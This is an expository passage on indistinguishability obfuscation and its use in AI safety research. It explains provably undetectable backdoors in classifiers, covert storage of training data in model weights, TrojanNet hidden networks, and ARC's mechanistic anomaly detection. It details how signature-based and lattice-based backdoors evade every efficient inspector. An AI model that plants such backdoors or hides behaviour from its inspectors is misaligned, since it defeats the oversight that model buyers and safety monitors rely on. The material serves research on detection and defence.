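For several years researchers had no general way to produce such proofs. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters supplied one using punctured pseudorandom functions. A punctured key computes the function at every input except a chosen one, and someone who holds that key cannot tell the function's value at that input from random bits.

The tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues already provides this. A seed x sits at the root, a pseudorandom generator G produces the two children of each node, and the bits of the input give the path to a leaf. In a tree with two levels, removing the input 10 leaves a punctured key of two strings, the one at the left child of the root and the one in the leaf for 11. The first gives the values for 00 and 01, and the second is the value for 11. The values for 10 and 11 are the two halves of the output of G on a string that the key does not contain,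 so the missing value looks random. With 128 levels, the punctured key contains 128 strings, one for each branch off the path to the removed input.

Sahai and Waters used this to carry out Diffie and Hellman's old plan. The obvious way to do so is insecure. It encrypts a message m as the pair (r, F(r) ⊕ m), where r is random and F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key K, and publishes an obfuscated program that computes this pair for any m and r. An eavesdropper who sees the pair can run the public program on the same r with a message of all zeros, get F(r), and XOR it with the second half of the pair to recover m.

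Their version inserts a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its input. The public program takes m and an n-bit string r, computes y = G(r) and returns (y, F(y) ⊕ m). The eavesdropper now sees y but not r, and the program gives no direct way to ask for F(y). The owner of K can compute F(y) and decrypt. To prove that the scheme is secure, *Program Obfuscation II* changes the eavesdropper's view of one ciphertext, with first part y*, in four steps:

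1. Replace K in the public program with the key punctured at y*, and write the value F(y*) into the program separately. The program still computes the same function, so iO makes the change undetectable.
2. Replace y*, which was an output of G, with a random string of 2n bits. By the security of G, no efficient reader notices.
3. Delete F(y*) from the program and have it return an error whenever y = y*. There are 2²ⁿ strings of that length and G can produce at most 2ⁿ of them, so with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ no input ever leads to y*. The program computes the same function as before, and iO applies again.
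4. Replace F(y*) in the ciphertext with random bits. The public program now contains only the punctured key, so no efficient reader notices this either.

After the last step, the ciphertext is a string of random bits independent of m. No efficient eavesdropper could detect any of the changes, so the original ciphertext revealed nothing useful about m.

The public program contained the key K from the start, and people could run it as often as they liked. The proof shows that they still cannot learn the value of F at the one point that matters. Because iO's guarantee only covers equivalent circuits, the proof uses a chain of programs in which each change either preserves the function or replaces something random-looking with something random. Such a chain can also link two programs that do different things, which is how Christiano and colleagues could later apply iO to circuits with and without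 a backdoor.

The method reaches a limit with a program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result. To show that obfuscating this program hides the key, the proof would replace it with a program that always encrypts 0. The two programs differ on nearly every input, so the proof has to puncture one input at a time, which takes exponentially many steps. Each step must then add only an exponentially small advantage, but an attacker can get a larger one against ordinary encryption by guessing. The lecture notes repair the proof with a special encryption scheme in which one type of key erases the message completely. They also cite a result by Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan that no standard construction can rely on iO and one-way functions alone.

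### From the first candidate to well-studied assumptions

Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed the first iO for all circuits. Slides from their talk, *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation, Or Sell Apple, Buy Samsung*, outline how it handles shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. An older theorem by Barrington shows how to turn such a circuit into a long product of small matrices. At each position in the product, one input bit selects between two matrices. The product is the identity matrix if the circuit outputs 0 and some other fixed matrix if it outputs 1. The designer then multiplies each matrix by random ones that cancel between neighbours, so a single matrix looks random but the whole product does not change.

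That alone is not enough, because a reader could combine the matrices in ways that don't correspond to any input. Garg and colleagues therefore encode the entries with a multilinear map, which lets anyone add and multiply the hidden numbers a limited number of times and check whether the final result is zero, but do nothing else with them.

To extend obfuscation from shallow circuits to all circuits, the designer encrypts C with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data. A user computes an encryption of C(x) and submits it to a small obfuscated program, along with a record of every step. The program checks the record, which a shallow circuit can do, and decrypts only if all the steps are right. Without the check, a user could submit the encryption of C itself and get the plain circuit back. *Program Obfuscation II* describes a version with two encryptions of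 C under two keys. The security proof can then replace the circuit in one encryption while the program decrypts with the key to the other, then switch keys and replace the circuit in the second.

Multilinear maps were the weak point, and researchers found attacks on many proposed versions, including the one used by the first candidate obfuscator. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues count that candidate's hardness assumption among those later shown to be insecure.

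From 2015 a second generation of constructions started from functional encryption instead. In functional encryption, a key for a function g lets its holder learn g(m) from an encryption of m, but nothing else about m. The obfuscated program contains an encryption of the circuit C, one key for each input bit, and a final key. The first key turns the encryption of C into two new encryptions, labelled 0 and 1. The next key turns each of those into two more, and so on, forming a tree. At the end of the path whose labels spell out the input x, the final key reveals C(x). To compute one output, a user follows only that path and doesn't have to generate the exponentially many encryptions in the rest of the tree.

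Huijia Lin and others then reduced how many hidden numbers the underlying map has to be able to multiply together in one product, first to a constant, later to three and finally to two. Maps that allow a single multiplication of two hidden numbers are well known from elliptic curves, where cryptographers call them pairings and have used them for many years. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai announced a construction that needs only these, and they published it in 2021. It rests on four assumptions:

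- Learning with errors (LWE): it is hard to solve a system of linear equations modulo a number when every equation contains a small random error.
- Learning parity with noise over a large prime: it is hard to solve such a system when most equations are exact but a small fraction have an arbitrary error.
- The symmetric external Diffie–Hellman assumption: on the two elliptic-curve groups that a pairing connects, nobody who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
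- A local pseudorandom generator whose output is polynomially longer than its seed, the kind that Chen and colleagues later used to fool discriminators.

Cryptographers trust this construction more than its predecessors mainly because they had already studied all four assumptions for other purposes. The construction needs strong forms of these assumptions, in which an attacker fails even with a running time of 2 to the power nᵋ for some small constant ε > 0, because the proof moves from one circuit to an equivalent one input by input. With 2ⁿ inputs, the loss at each step has to be tiny.

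A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break the third assumption, so anyone who publishes a program obfuscated this way has to consider that someone may keep a copy until such a machine exists.

### Functions that can be hidden better

Virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, but some functions allow it. The easiest cases are functions that a tester can learn completely from queries. The obfuscator queries the function, learns it and writes a fresh circuit, which cannot reveal more than the queries did. A pure parity check is one example, because 128 queries determine it.

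A point function outputs 1 on a single string p and 0 everywhere else, like a password check. Goldwasser and Rothblum review several ways to hide p. If all parties can query a truly random function R, the program can store R(p) and compare it with R(x) for each input x. Someone who reads the program then learns only R(p) about p. Ran Canetti and Hoeteck Wee hid p without R, using unusually strong versions of a Diffie–Hellman assumption and of one-way permutations.

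Wichs and Zirdelis extended this to a much larger class in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*. A compute-and-compare program contains a function g and a target y, and accepts x exactly when g(x) = y. They obfuscate such programs in the virtual black-box sense under LWE alone, provided that y is hard to predict even for someone who knows g. The class includes point functions with a random p, where g is the identity function and y = p.

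P and T from the impossibility proof both belong to this class. P compares its input with α and releases β if they match, while T computes Q(α) and compares the result with β. Each can be hidden alone, but they cannot be hidden together, because the obfuscated P returns β to anyone who knows α, so β is no longer unpredictable. A secret that is safe in one program may therefore become readable once a related program is also published.

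For the parity circuit, a designer could leave the parity check in plain form and obfuscate only the block that compares x with s. A reader could not find s or tell whether the block ever outputs 1. But the block would be easy to see, and a cautious buyer could remove it without knowing what it did. iO applied to the whole circuit better matches the problem of hidden secrets in models because it leaves no separate part to remove.

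### Mixing reversible circuits

Canetti and colleagues propose a different approach to general obfuscation that needs almost no algebra. Like commercial tools, their method makes small random changes, but to reversible circuits rather than ordinary code. A reversible circuit has n wires, each carrying one bit throughout. Each gate acts on three wires i, j and k, replacing the bit sᵢ with sᵢ ⊕ h(sⱼ, sₖ), where h is some function of two bits. Applying the same gate twice restores the original bits. Any ordinary circuit has a reversible version of about the same size.

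These circuits are easy to change without affecting what they compute. One can insert a gate followed by its own copy anywhere, or swap two neighbouring gates that act on separate wires. The obfuscator makes a great many such local changes at random to "thermalize" the circuit, a term borrowed from statistical physics. The original structure should disappear, much as temperature differences in a metal bar disappear as heat spreads.

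Their argument has two parts. The first assumes an obfuscator that works only on random circuits of limited length, and uses it to build one for all circuits, with a guarantee stronger than iO. Let C be a circuit made up of C₁ followed by C₂, and let R be a random circuit. The construction requires a new assumption that no efficient reader can distinguish a long random circuit equivalent to C from two long random circuits joined end to end, the first equivalent to C₁ followed by R, and the second equivalent to R run backwards followed by C₂. The second part of the argument proposes candidate ways to obfuscate random circuits by local changes and a plan for analysing them, but gives no proof.

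It is hard to know how much confidence the assumption deserves, because it concerns circuits drawn at random from all those of a given length that compute a given function, and nobody knows how to draw such circuits efficiently. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption might therefore be false without any efficient experiment being able to show it. The approach is attractive because it would add less overhead than the other constructions, which use layers of encryption. A circuit with n wires and m gates would keep its n wires, and the number of gates would grow by a factor polynomial in n and the security level, which is still large.

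### Costs and attacks by late 2026

Early implementations of iO were far from practical. In 2017 a team needed 23.5 minutes to obfuscate a function that outputs the AND of 32 bits, and the result took up 11.6 gigabytes. They estimated that an obfuscated version of AES, the standard encryption circuit, would occupy 18 million gigabytes and take about 272 years to run once.

In theory the overhead can be much smaller. One earlier method turns a program of size s with n input bits into one of size 2s plus a polynomial in n, where size is the length of the circuit's description. But Lu and colleagues proved that, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, an efficient iO for circuits with many output bits must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. They also proved, under the same condition, that no general method can obfuscate a program that uses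 a large public table while leaving the table unchanged, if the size of the result may depend only on the program.

The most ambitious recent attempt at an efficient construction is *Diamond iO*, by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025, last revised June 2026). They replace the repeated encryption along the tree with plain matrix products. They estimate that this makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, so that nearly all the running time now goes to the functional encryption itself. They still describe iO as far from practical. Their proof for general circuits also assumes an idealised pseudorandom function that all parties can query.

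Suegami and Bottazzi work on a project named Machina iO. The May 2026 version of the roadmap from PSE, an Ethereum research group, scheduled the first complete obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of that year. Input length is a sensible target because a program with only 20 input bits has about a million possible inputs, so its owner can hide its workings perfectly by publishing a table of all the outputs. For 64 bits, the table for a single output bit would take up more than two billion gigabytes.

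Much of the other recent work concerns assumptions. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumptions that some applications need. It shows how to obfuscate programs with inputs of unlimited length using an iO that is secure only against polynomial-time attackers, where earlier methods needed a stronger form. The guarantee covers pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular weak system of arithmetic. The paper also replaces iO with a variant whose failure an efficient test could expose. Ordinary iO lacks this property because nobody can efficiently check that two large circuits agree on every input.

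Two results found with AI in autumn 2026 are closely related to these assumptions but do not refute them. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT beats exponential time, but the 2021 construction needs only the much weaker assumption that its problems resist attacks that take 2 to the power nᵋ steps for some small ε. Anthropic's quantum algorithm applies to structured lattices, not the unstructured ones used in plain LWE.

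Constructions meant to survive quantum computers rely on less reliable assumptions. Most of them release extra hints about LWE secrets so that users can decrypt the final output, and their security depends on the hints revealing nothing else. Cryptanalysts have broken several such assumptions. Diamond iO depends on private-coin evasive LWE, and researchers have found counterexamples to some versions of it. It also depends on a new assumption, all-product LWE, which the Diamond iO paper argues avoids a known attack. In December 2025, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan wrote that every lattice-based candidate relied on new, non-standard assumptions, many of them already broken. They proved that, given the strong form of LWE, general iO could be built from a suitable obfuscator that only handles pseudorandom functions. Nobody has yet built that obfuscator from standard assumptions that would survive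 a quantum computer.

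## 2017 to 2022: the first proofs that a trained network can hide something

Extra information can be put into a neural network without an obfuscator, because most networks have far more weights than their task requires and store each weight with more digits than it needs. Experiments in 2017 and 2020 showed how much information this spare capacity can hold, but the experimenters could not prove that a determined inspector would miss it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some networks every efficient inspector would miss what was hidden.

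### Training data in the spare digits

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov considered a hypothetical company that trains a model on private data using someone else's code. The code's supplier never sees the data or watches the training. The company measures the model's accuracy on held-out data, checks that it is not much more accurate on the training data, and then publishes it. Song and colleagues asked how much of the private data the supplier could recover from the published model.

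A supplier who can read a model's weights can recover a great deal of its training data. Each weight was a 32-bit number, and in most tasks the researchers could overwrite almost 20 of those bits without lowering accuracy. A model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic carried 57 million bits of compressed text this way, equivalent to 70% of its training set, and its accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60%.

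An attacker with only black-box access can extract less data. In this version of the attack, the supplier's code adds meaningless images to the training set and stores private data in their labels, which the model memorises. The researchers recovered 17 recognisable photographs from a classifier that only labelled faces as male or female, using 170,000 queries at one bit per query. The classifier's accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Harder tasks left less room for hidden data, and a network that recognised 530 people lost 3.7 points when it memorised 44 photographs.

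The hiding worked only because the company checked nothing except accuracy. If it had looked at the face classifier's training set, it would have found three times as many meaningless images as real ones. Song and colleagues encrypted the newsgroup text before storing it, so someone who read the weights could not have decoded it. But a suspicious company could still have removed the text without decoding it, by setting the same low-order bits to zero, with a similarly small loss of accuracy.

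### A second network in the same weights

In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) wanted a method that would work even against an inspector who has all the weights, understands the method and knows what task the hidden network performs, but doesn't have the key.

The key determines a permutation that rearranges the weights within each layer, turning a network for one task into a network for another. Guo and colleagues trained both networks at once and called the result a TrojanNet. They used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, and two common tests, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred categories of image. The shared weights scored 94.33% on CIFAR-10 and 75.15% on CIFAR-100, while separate networks scored 94.45% and 75.14%. Even when four tasks shared the weights, none lost much more than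 half a percentage point.

An inspector could have noticed the extra tasks in these experiments, because the network stored a separate set of normalisation values for each key. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiments with a kind of normalisation that stores no such values, and sharing the weights among all four tasks then reduced accuracy somewhat more than before.

Their claim that detection is infeasible rests on a theorem. Given a network, some labelled examples of the suspected task and an error threshold, it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation of the weights brings the error below the threshold. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The post *TrojanNet* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes the hidden network as "NP-hard to detect". Another concern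 on the page is that such techniques could defeat inspection methods that rely on a network's parts being naturally separate.

The theorem shows only that, unless P = NP, no fast method works on every network. The proof uses specially built one-layer models whose examples encode logic and ordering puzzles, so a fast method might still succeed on every network that anyone trains in practice. Guo and colleagues did not prove that detection is hard when the key is random and the network comes from ordinary training, which is the proof a cryptographer would want.

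The theorem also addresses a slightly different question from whether somebody planted a network. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to match those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, against 93.35% for a network trained on it. A detector with a threshold of 90% would therefore give false positives. An arbitrary permutation can contain a lot of information. Writing one down for a single layer of 36,864 weights takes about half a million bits, so most of the "hidden" network is in the permutation. A key of a few hundred bits could not encode a network, so a short key that reveals a working one would be good evidence that somebody planted it. But the NP-completeness proof covers arbitrary permutations and does not show that short keys are hard to find.

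### What "undetectable" means

By 2022 researchers had published many ways to plant backdoors and many ways to find them. They usually called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that this leads to a cycle of new detectors and new backdoors that evade them, and proposed a definition that also covers detectors nobody has invented yet.

The definition starts from Train, the training algorithm that the client asked for. A backdoor consists of two more algorithms:

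- Backdoor learns from the same kind of data as Train and returns a classifier h together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is within a fixed distance of x but for which h gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any source of data, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. Black-box undetectability requires this only for distinguishers that can query the classifier, while white-box undetectability requires it even for those that see the classifier's full description.

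A backdoored classifier that meets either condition must be about as accurate as an honest one, or a simple accuracy test would distinguish them. Triggers must also be very rare in ordinary data. Undetectability is relative to Train, so an odd-looking network can qualify if honest training produces equally odd ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked what people can learn from seeing a backdoor in use. Suppose an observer has the classifier and can choose inputs for the key's owner to run Activate on. The backdoor is non-replicable if this observer has at most a negligible advantage over someone with only the classifier in finding a new pair of nearby inputs that the classifier answers differently. The definition compares the two people because the classifier may have adversarial examples anyway, which are slightly altered inputs that change its answer even without a backdoor.

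### Recognising a trigger without being able to make one

By their first theorem, if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. She can sign any message with the signing key, and anyone can check the signature with the verification key. No efficient forger can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages the forger chose. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

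The backdoored model consists of the original classifier and a signature check that contains the verification key. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the message determines the output, and otherwise the original classifier does. In the example of the bank that buys a loan classifier, a dishonest supplier could get any application approved by changing unimportant digits so that they form a valid signature. If a signature is n bits long, the change affects at most n + 1 bits, so the input has to be longer than n + 1 bits.

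The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input would mean forging a signature, so no efficient tester can find one or tell the models apart by querying them. Even an observer who has seen many triggers can't efficiently produce a new one, because it would need a new signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so a reader of the weights can find the backdoor. The reader can then delete the check, or copy it and run it on any input to learn whether that input would activate the backdoor. The copied check is a discriminator, and it takes less compute to run than the model because it is only one part of it. Extracting even one trigger is still infeasible, because that requires the signing key, which is not in the model.

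The circuit from the first section that stores f(s) instead of s also recognizes the secret without letting anyone extract it from the circuit, but anyone who sees s used once learns the whole secret. By contrast, with signatures, an observer who sees a signed loan application can resubmit it unchanged but cannot get a different one approved.

This matters because safety testers often search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Their search could find nothing even though a monitor with white-box access would catch every case of misbehaviour as it happened. A proof that nobody can find a trigger is therefore not evidence that a discriminator is hard to learn.

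Further training by the buyer may not erase the backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how small changes in it affect the error. The buyer's data contain no valid signatures, so the signature check always gives the same answer. In most natural versions, small changes to the check's weights then have no effect, so gradient descent doesn't adjust them. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original, so changing one weight slightly cannot affect the output, though a buyer who tried to train it would notice that it didn't change.

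Goldwasser and colleagues considered using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to hide the signature check from anyone inspecting the network, but concluded that its guarantee was too weak to give white-box undetectability. The guarantee doesn't directly apply to the honest and backdoored classifiers because they compute different functions. Ordinary training also doesn't produce obfuscated circuits, so an obfuscated network would stand out.

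### A backdoor in the random numbers

To get white-box undetectability, they turned to simpler networks whose first layer is random. The main example is the method of random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by the corresponding coordinate of gᵢ. The algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the numbers bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

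The dishonest supplier runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution that depends on a secret vector s. They look normal, except that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input therefore shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 3.6), three and a half turns later, is about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes the original sum was not extremely close to zero.

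The vectors gᵢ lie in thin layers evenly spaced along the direction of s, so researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows s can see the layers immediately, but without s, telling these vectors from normally distributed ones is at least as hard as certain problems about general lattices. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard even for quantum computers: estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, or finding a full set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

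Under that assumption, no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Existing detectors that look for unusual statistical patterns in a model's internal responses must therefore fail on these backdoors, and so must any future detector that can't solve the lattice problems.

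The planted change can be small. If the input has d coordinates, s can be nonzero in only d^(1/c) of them, for any constant c. With 10,000 coordinates and c = 2, the owner of the key would change 100. But the underlying lattice problem would then also have only about 100 dimensions, so for a given input size, a less noticeable change gives weaker security.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for a hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The secret is a direction in which the random weights vary more than they should. Moving an input in that direction makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the classifier towards a positive answer, but this backdoor cannot push it towards a negative one. The proof relies on the planted clique problem being hard. In a group of n people, a coin flip decides whether each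 pair are friends, and the problem is to tell whether someone has secretly made everyone in a subgroup friends with each other. Researchers widely believe this is infeasible when the subgroup is much smaller than √n.

Both of these backdoors are easy to copy. With Fourier features, the trigger for x is x + s. No efficient inspection of the model can reveal s, but anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then use the backdoor on any input they like. They can also check the weights for layers along s and prove that the supplier planted the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

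These results are also an obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples but had a white-box undetectable backdoor. Any efficient test that passed the honest classifiers would also pass the backdoored ones, in which every input has an adversarial example. To tell them apart, an efficient test would need information about how the supplier trained the classifier as well as the classifier itself.

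### How much the planter gains

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that both white-box constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The random first layer also stays fixed during training, whereas ordinary deep learning usually starts from random weights and changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not know whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive such training, and called their result a proof of concept.

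A more serious problem is that the Fourier-feature backdoor's key may give its owner no advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the backdoor's triggers require much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples, about d^ε for some small ε compared with about √d. But they did not analyse how well an outsider could do by searching the weights for adversarial examples without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the owner can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do, so a strength above 1 means the key helps. They report that the Fourier-feature backdoor's strength is below 1, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

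The proof of undetectability still holds, and s is still hidden. But an attacker doesn't need s, because an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those s provides. The 2022 paper therefore proved that a network can hide a secret from everyone who reads it, but did not show that knowing the secret gives much advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their own construction, for a class of deep networks, has strength far above 1.

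### Who supplies the randomness

In the white-box constructions, the supplier departs from honest training only in how it chooses the random numbers. Inspecting those numbers afterwards doesn't help, because they look random. A supplier who chooses them could also plant the backdoor and still give the client a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

The client therefore needs a trustworthy source of randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that the supplier could prove it sampled them correctly. Alternatively, several servers could generate them together with a protocol that works if at least one server is honest.

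The client needs the proof of correct training as well as trusted random numbers, because without the proof the supplier could ignore the numbers. With both, the agreed algorithm, data and random numbers determine the model, so the supplier has no freedom to hide anything in it. This would rule out the signature backdoor, since adding a signature check departs from the agreed algorithm. It would also rule out the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, which tampers only with the randomness of the first layer.

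Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only a client who buys computing power and already knows exactly what to run. Many clients pay for expertise, and a supplier who designs the training method could build a backdoor into it. Goldwasser and colleagues left that case open. They also proposed averaging the model's answers over randomly altered copies of each input, which can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows roughly how large the planted changes are.

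If no one has tampered with the training algorithm, the data or the random numbers, any secret in the model arose through training. The 2022 proofs do not cover that case, because in them a supplier chooses the secret and then builds the model around it.

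## 2022 to 2023: can the discriminator always be learned along with the model?

In 2022 Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, asked a question about circuits in general, including those in which nobody has planted anything. Suppose a circuit C outputs 1 on some inputs because of one mechanism and on other inputs because of a clearly different one. Is there always an efficient procedure that takes an input x with C(x) = 1 and determines which mechanism produced the output? ARC adopted "yes" as its working conjecture, partly because it would be convenient if true, and looked for counterexamples.

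### Good pictures for bad reasons

The question came from the diamond-in-the-vault example, where people choose plans using the camera pictures that a model predicts. On ordinary days, the predicted pictures are consistent with each other because the model expects the cameras to show a real room. If a thief feeds the cameras a convincing fake, the pictures are still consistent, but only because the thief designed them to be. The model's computation should therefore differ between the two cases.

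ARC hoped to catch tampering from that difference alone, without describing in advance what tampering looks like. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The user collects many situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and works out how the model predicts that it will appear. The user then flags any new plan for which the model makes the same prediction in a different way. The aim, according to the AXRP interview, is a guarantee that a system handles new situations with the same mechanisms it used in training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds that the user doesn't have to understand everything the model does or guess what might trigger bad behaviour.

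ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that discriminators will become more necessary. If protecting people gets harder, for example because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, plans that only look good will eventually outnumber plans that are good. A search for a plan whose predicted pictures look good will then usually find a bad one.

Better training data would not help if no efficient discriminator exists. Suppose a trainer had perfect labels for every situation and used them to train a second network to report whether the diamond is safe. The training would reward honest answers, but no network of reasonable size could compute them.

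### A test that takes 561 for a prime

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. Fermat stated in 1640 that if n is prime, then aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, for every whole number a below n. The Fermat test for primes picks a random a below n, computes aⁿ mod n by repeated squaring, and passes n if the result is a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2, so the remainder is 2 and 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails and must be composite. A composite number that passes by luck will usually fail with a second choice of a.

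The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. By another form of Fermat's theorem, aᵖ⁻¹ leaves the remainder 1 modulo a prime p, unless p divides a. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ is 1 modulo each prime factor that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ has the same remainder as a modulo 3, 11 and 17, and therefore modulo 561. This coincidence among three factors is a different reason for passing than a prime has, since a prime's only prime factor is itself.

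Such coincidences are rare. Below 10¹⁶ there are more than a billion primes for every Carmichael number, so someone who ran the test on random numbers would reasonably conclude that it detects primes. But the test can mislead them when they search for a number with some further property. For example, no prime above 5 ends in 5, but a search for one with the Fermat test will eventually return 1105, which is 5 × 13 × 17 and another Carmichael number. Someone who searches for a plan with good predicted pictures runs the same risk when no available plan can protect the diamond.

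For primes, a discriminator does exist. The Rabin–Miller test looks at how the powers of a arrive at 1. It divides n − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, which for 561 gives 35, then raises a to that power and squares repeatedly. With a = 2, the results are:

| Exponent | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 |

The square of 67 is 1 modulo 561, although 67 is neither 1 nor −1. This can't happen modulo a prime p. If y² is 1, then p divides (y − 1)(y + 1), so it divides one of the two factors, and y is 1 or −1. So 561 is composite. We can also find its factors this way, since 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 68 shares the factor 17. The Rabin–Miller test shows that 561 is composite for all but ten of the 560 possible values of a.

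A randomised version of the AKS test also works. It replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a variable, and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ modulo n. For n = 5 and a = 1, the expansion is 1 + 5X + 10X² + 10X³ + 5X⁴ + X⁵, and all but the first and last terms vanish modulo 5. For n = 4, the term 6X² leaves 2X² modulo 4, so 4 fails. A large n would give too many terms to write down, so the test treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r and keeps only r terms. Composite numbers still fail with high probability.

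So the primality case isn't a counterexample. Christiano kept returning to it because a person can know the Fermat test and have no idea how to get from it to a better one, as was true of mathematicians until the 1970s.

561 and a prime may pass by the same mechanism, because both satisfy a single condition: n has no repeated prime factor, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. Christiano considered the possibility of a precise definition of "mechanism" under which they share one but honest and doctored pictures do not. More generally, he hoped that whenever an argument for why C often outputs 1 splits into two cases, either an efficient procedure can tell the cases apart or a better argument can merge them.

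### Determinants and gliders

In Christiano's other examples the discriminator is easier to find. The determinant of a square matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of picking entries so that each row and column has exactly one. Suppose C is given a large matrix that is mostly zeros, with pseudorandom numbers from a large finite field in the other positions, and outputs 1 if the determinant is zero. The determinant is usually zero because every pick includes a zero, which makes all the products zero. Very rarely, some products are nonzero but cancel out.

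To tell which has happened, one can put new random numbers in the nonzero positions and recompute the determinant. The matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) has determinant 12 − 12 = 0, but almost any other four numbers would give a nonzero determinant. If the second column contained only zeros, the determinant would be zero for any numbers in the first column.

Christiano's other example uses Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its eight neighbours. The input x fills the middle 1,000 by 1,000 cells of a 10,000 by 10,000 grid. C simulates a million steps and outputs 1 if any cell on the right edge ever comes alive. When this happens, the cause is usually a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Much more rarely, some other moving pattern reaches the edge first, and anyone watching the grid can tell the two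 cases apart.

### The obfuscated circuit

Obfuscation seems to provide the missing counterexample. Let C₀(x) = A(x) or B(x). The parity circuit from the first section is too easy, because a buyer who knows that A is a parity can separate the two mechanisms with two queries. Instead, let A(x) be the first bit of a pseudorandom function with a secret key K. Let B(x) be true only when x equals a secret string s, chosen so that A(s) = 0. The designer obfuscates C₀ with iO and publishes only the result, C.

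A small discriminator exists. It contains K, and for any x with C(x) = 1 it computes A(x). If A(x) = 1, C's output came from A, and otherwise it came from B. This takes less computation than running C.

But nobody can efficiently work out this discriminator from C. Even given s, an efficient reader can't tell it apart from the other inputs on which C outputs 1, which make up about half of all inputs. The values of A follow no pattern that such a reader could detect, so the reader can't spot a single wrong value. Christiano and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024, assuming that iO and one-way functions exist.

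Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what exactly the conjecture promises. Joe Benton pointed out, in reply to Christiano, that "being able to distinguish between mechanisms" can mean two things:

- Existence: there is an efficient algorithm that takes an input x and outputs which mechanism the model M uses on x.
- Construction: there is an efficient algorithm that takes the model M and outputs a program P. When someone runs P on an input x, it outputs in reasonable time which mechanism M uses on x.

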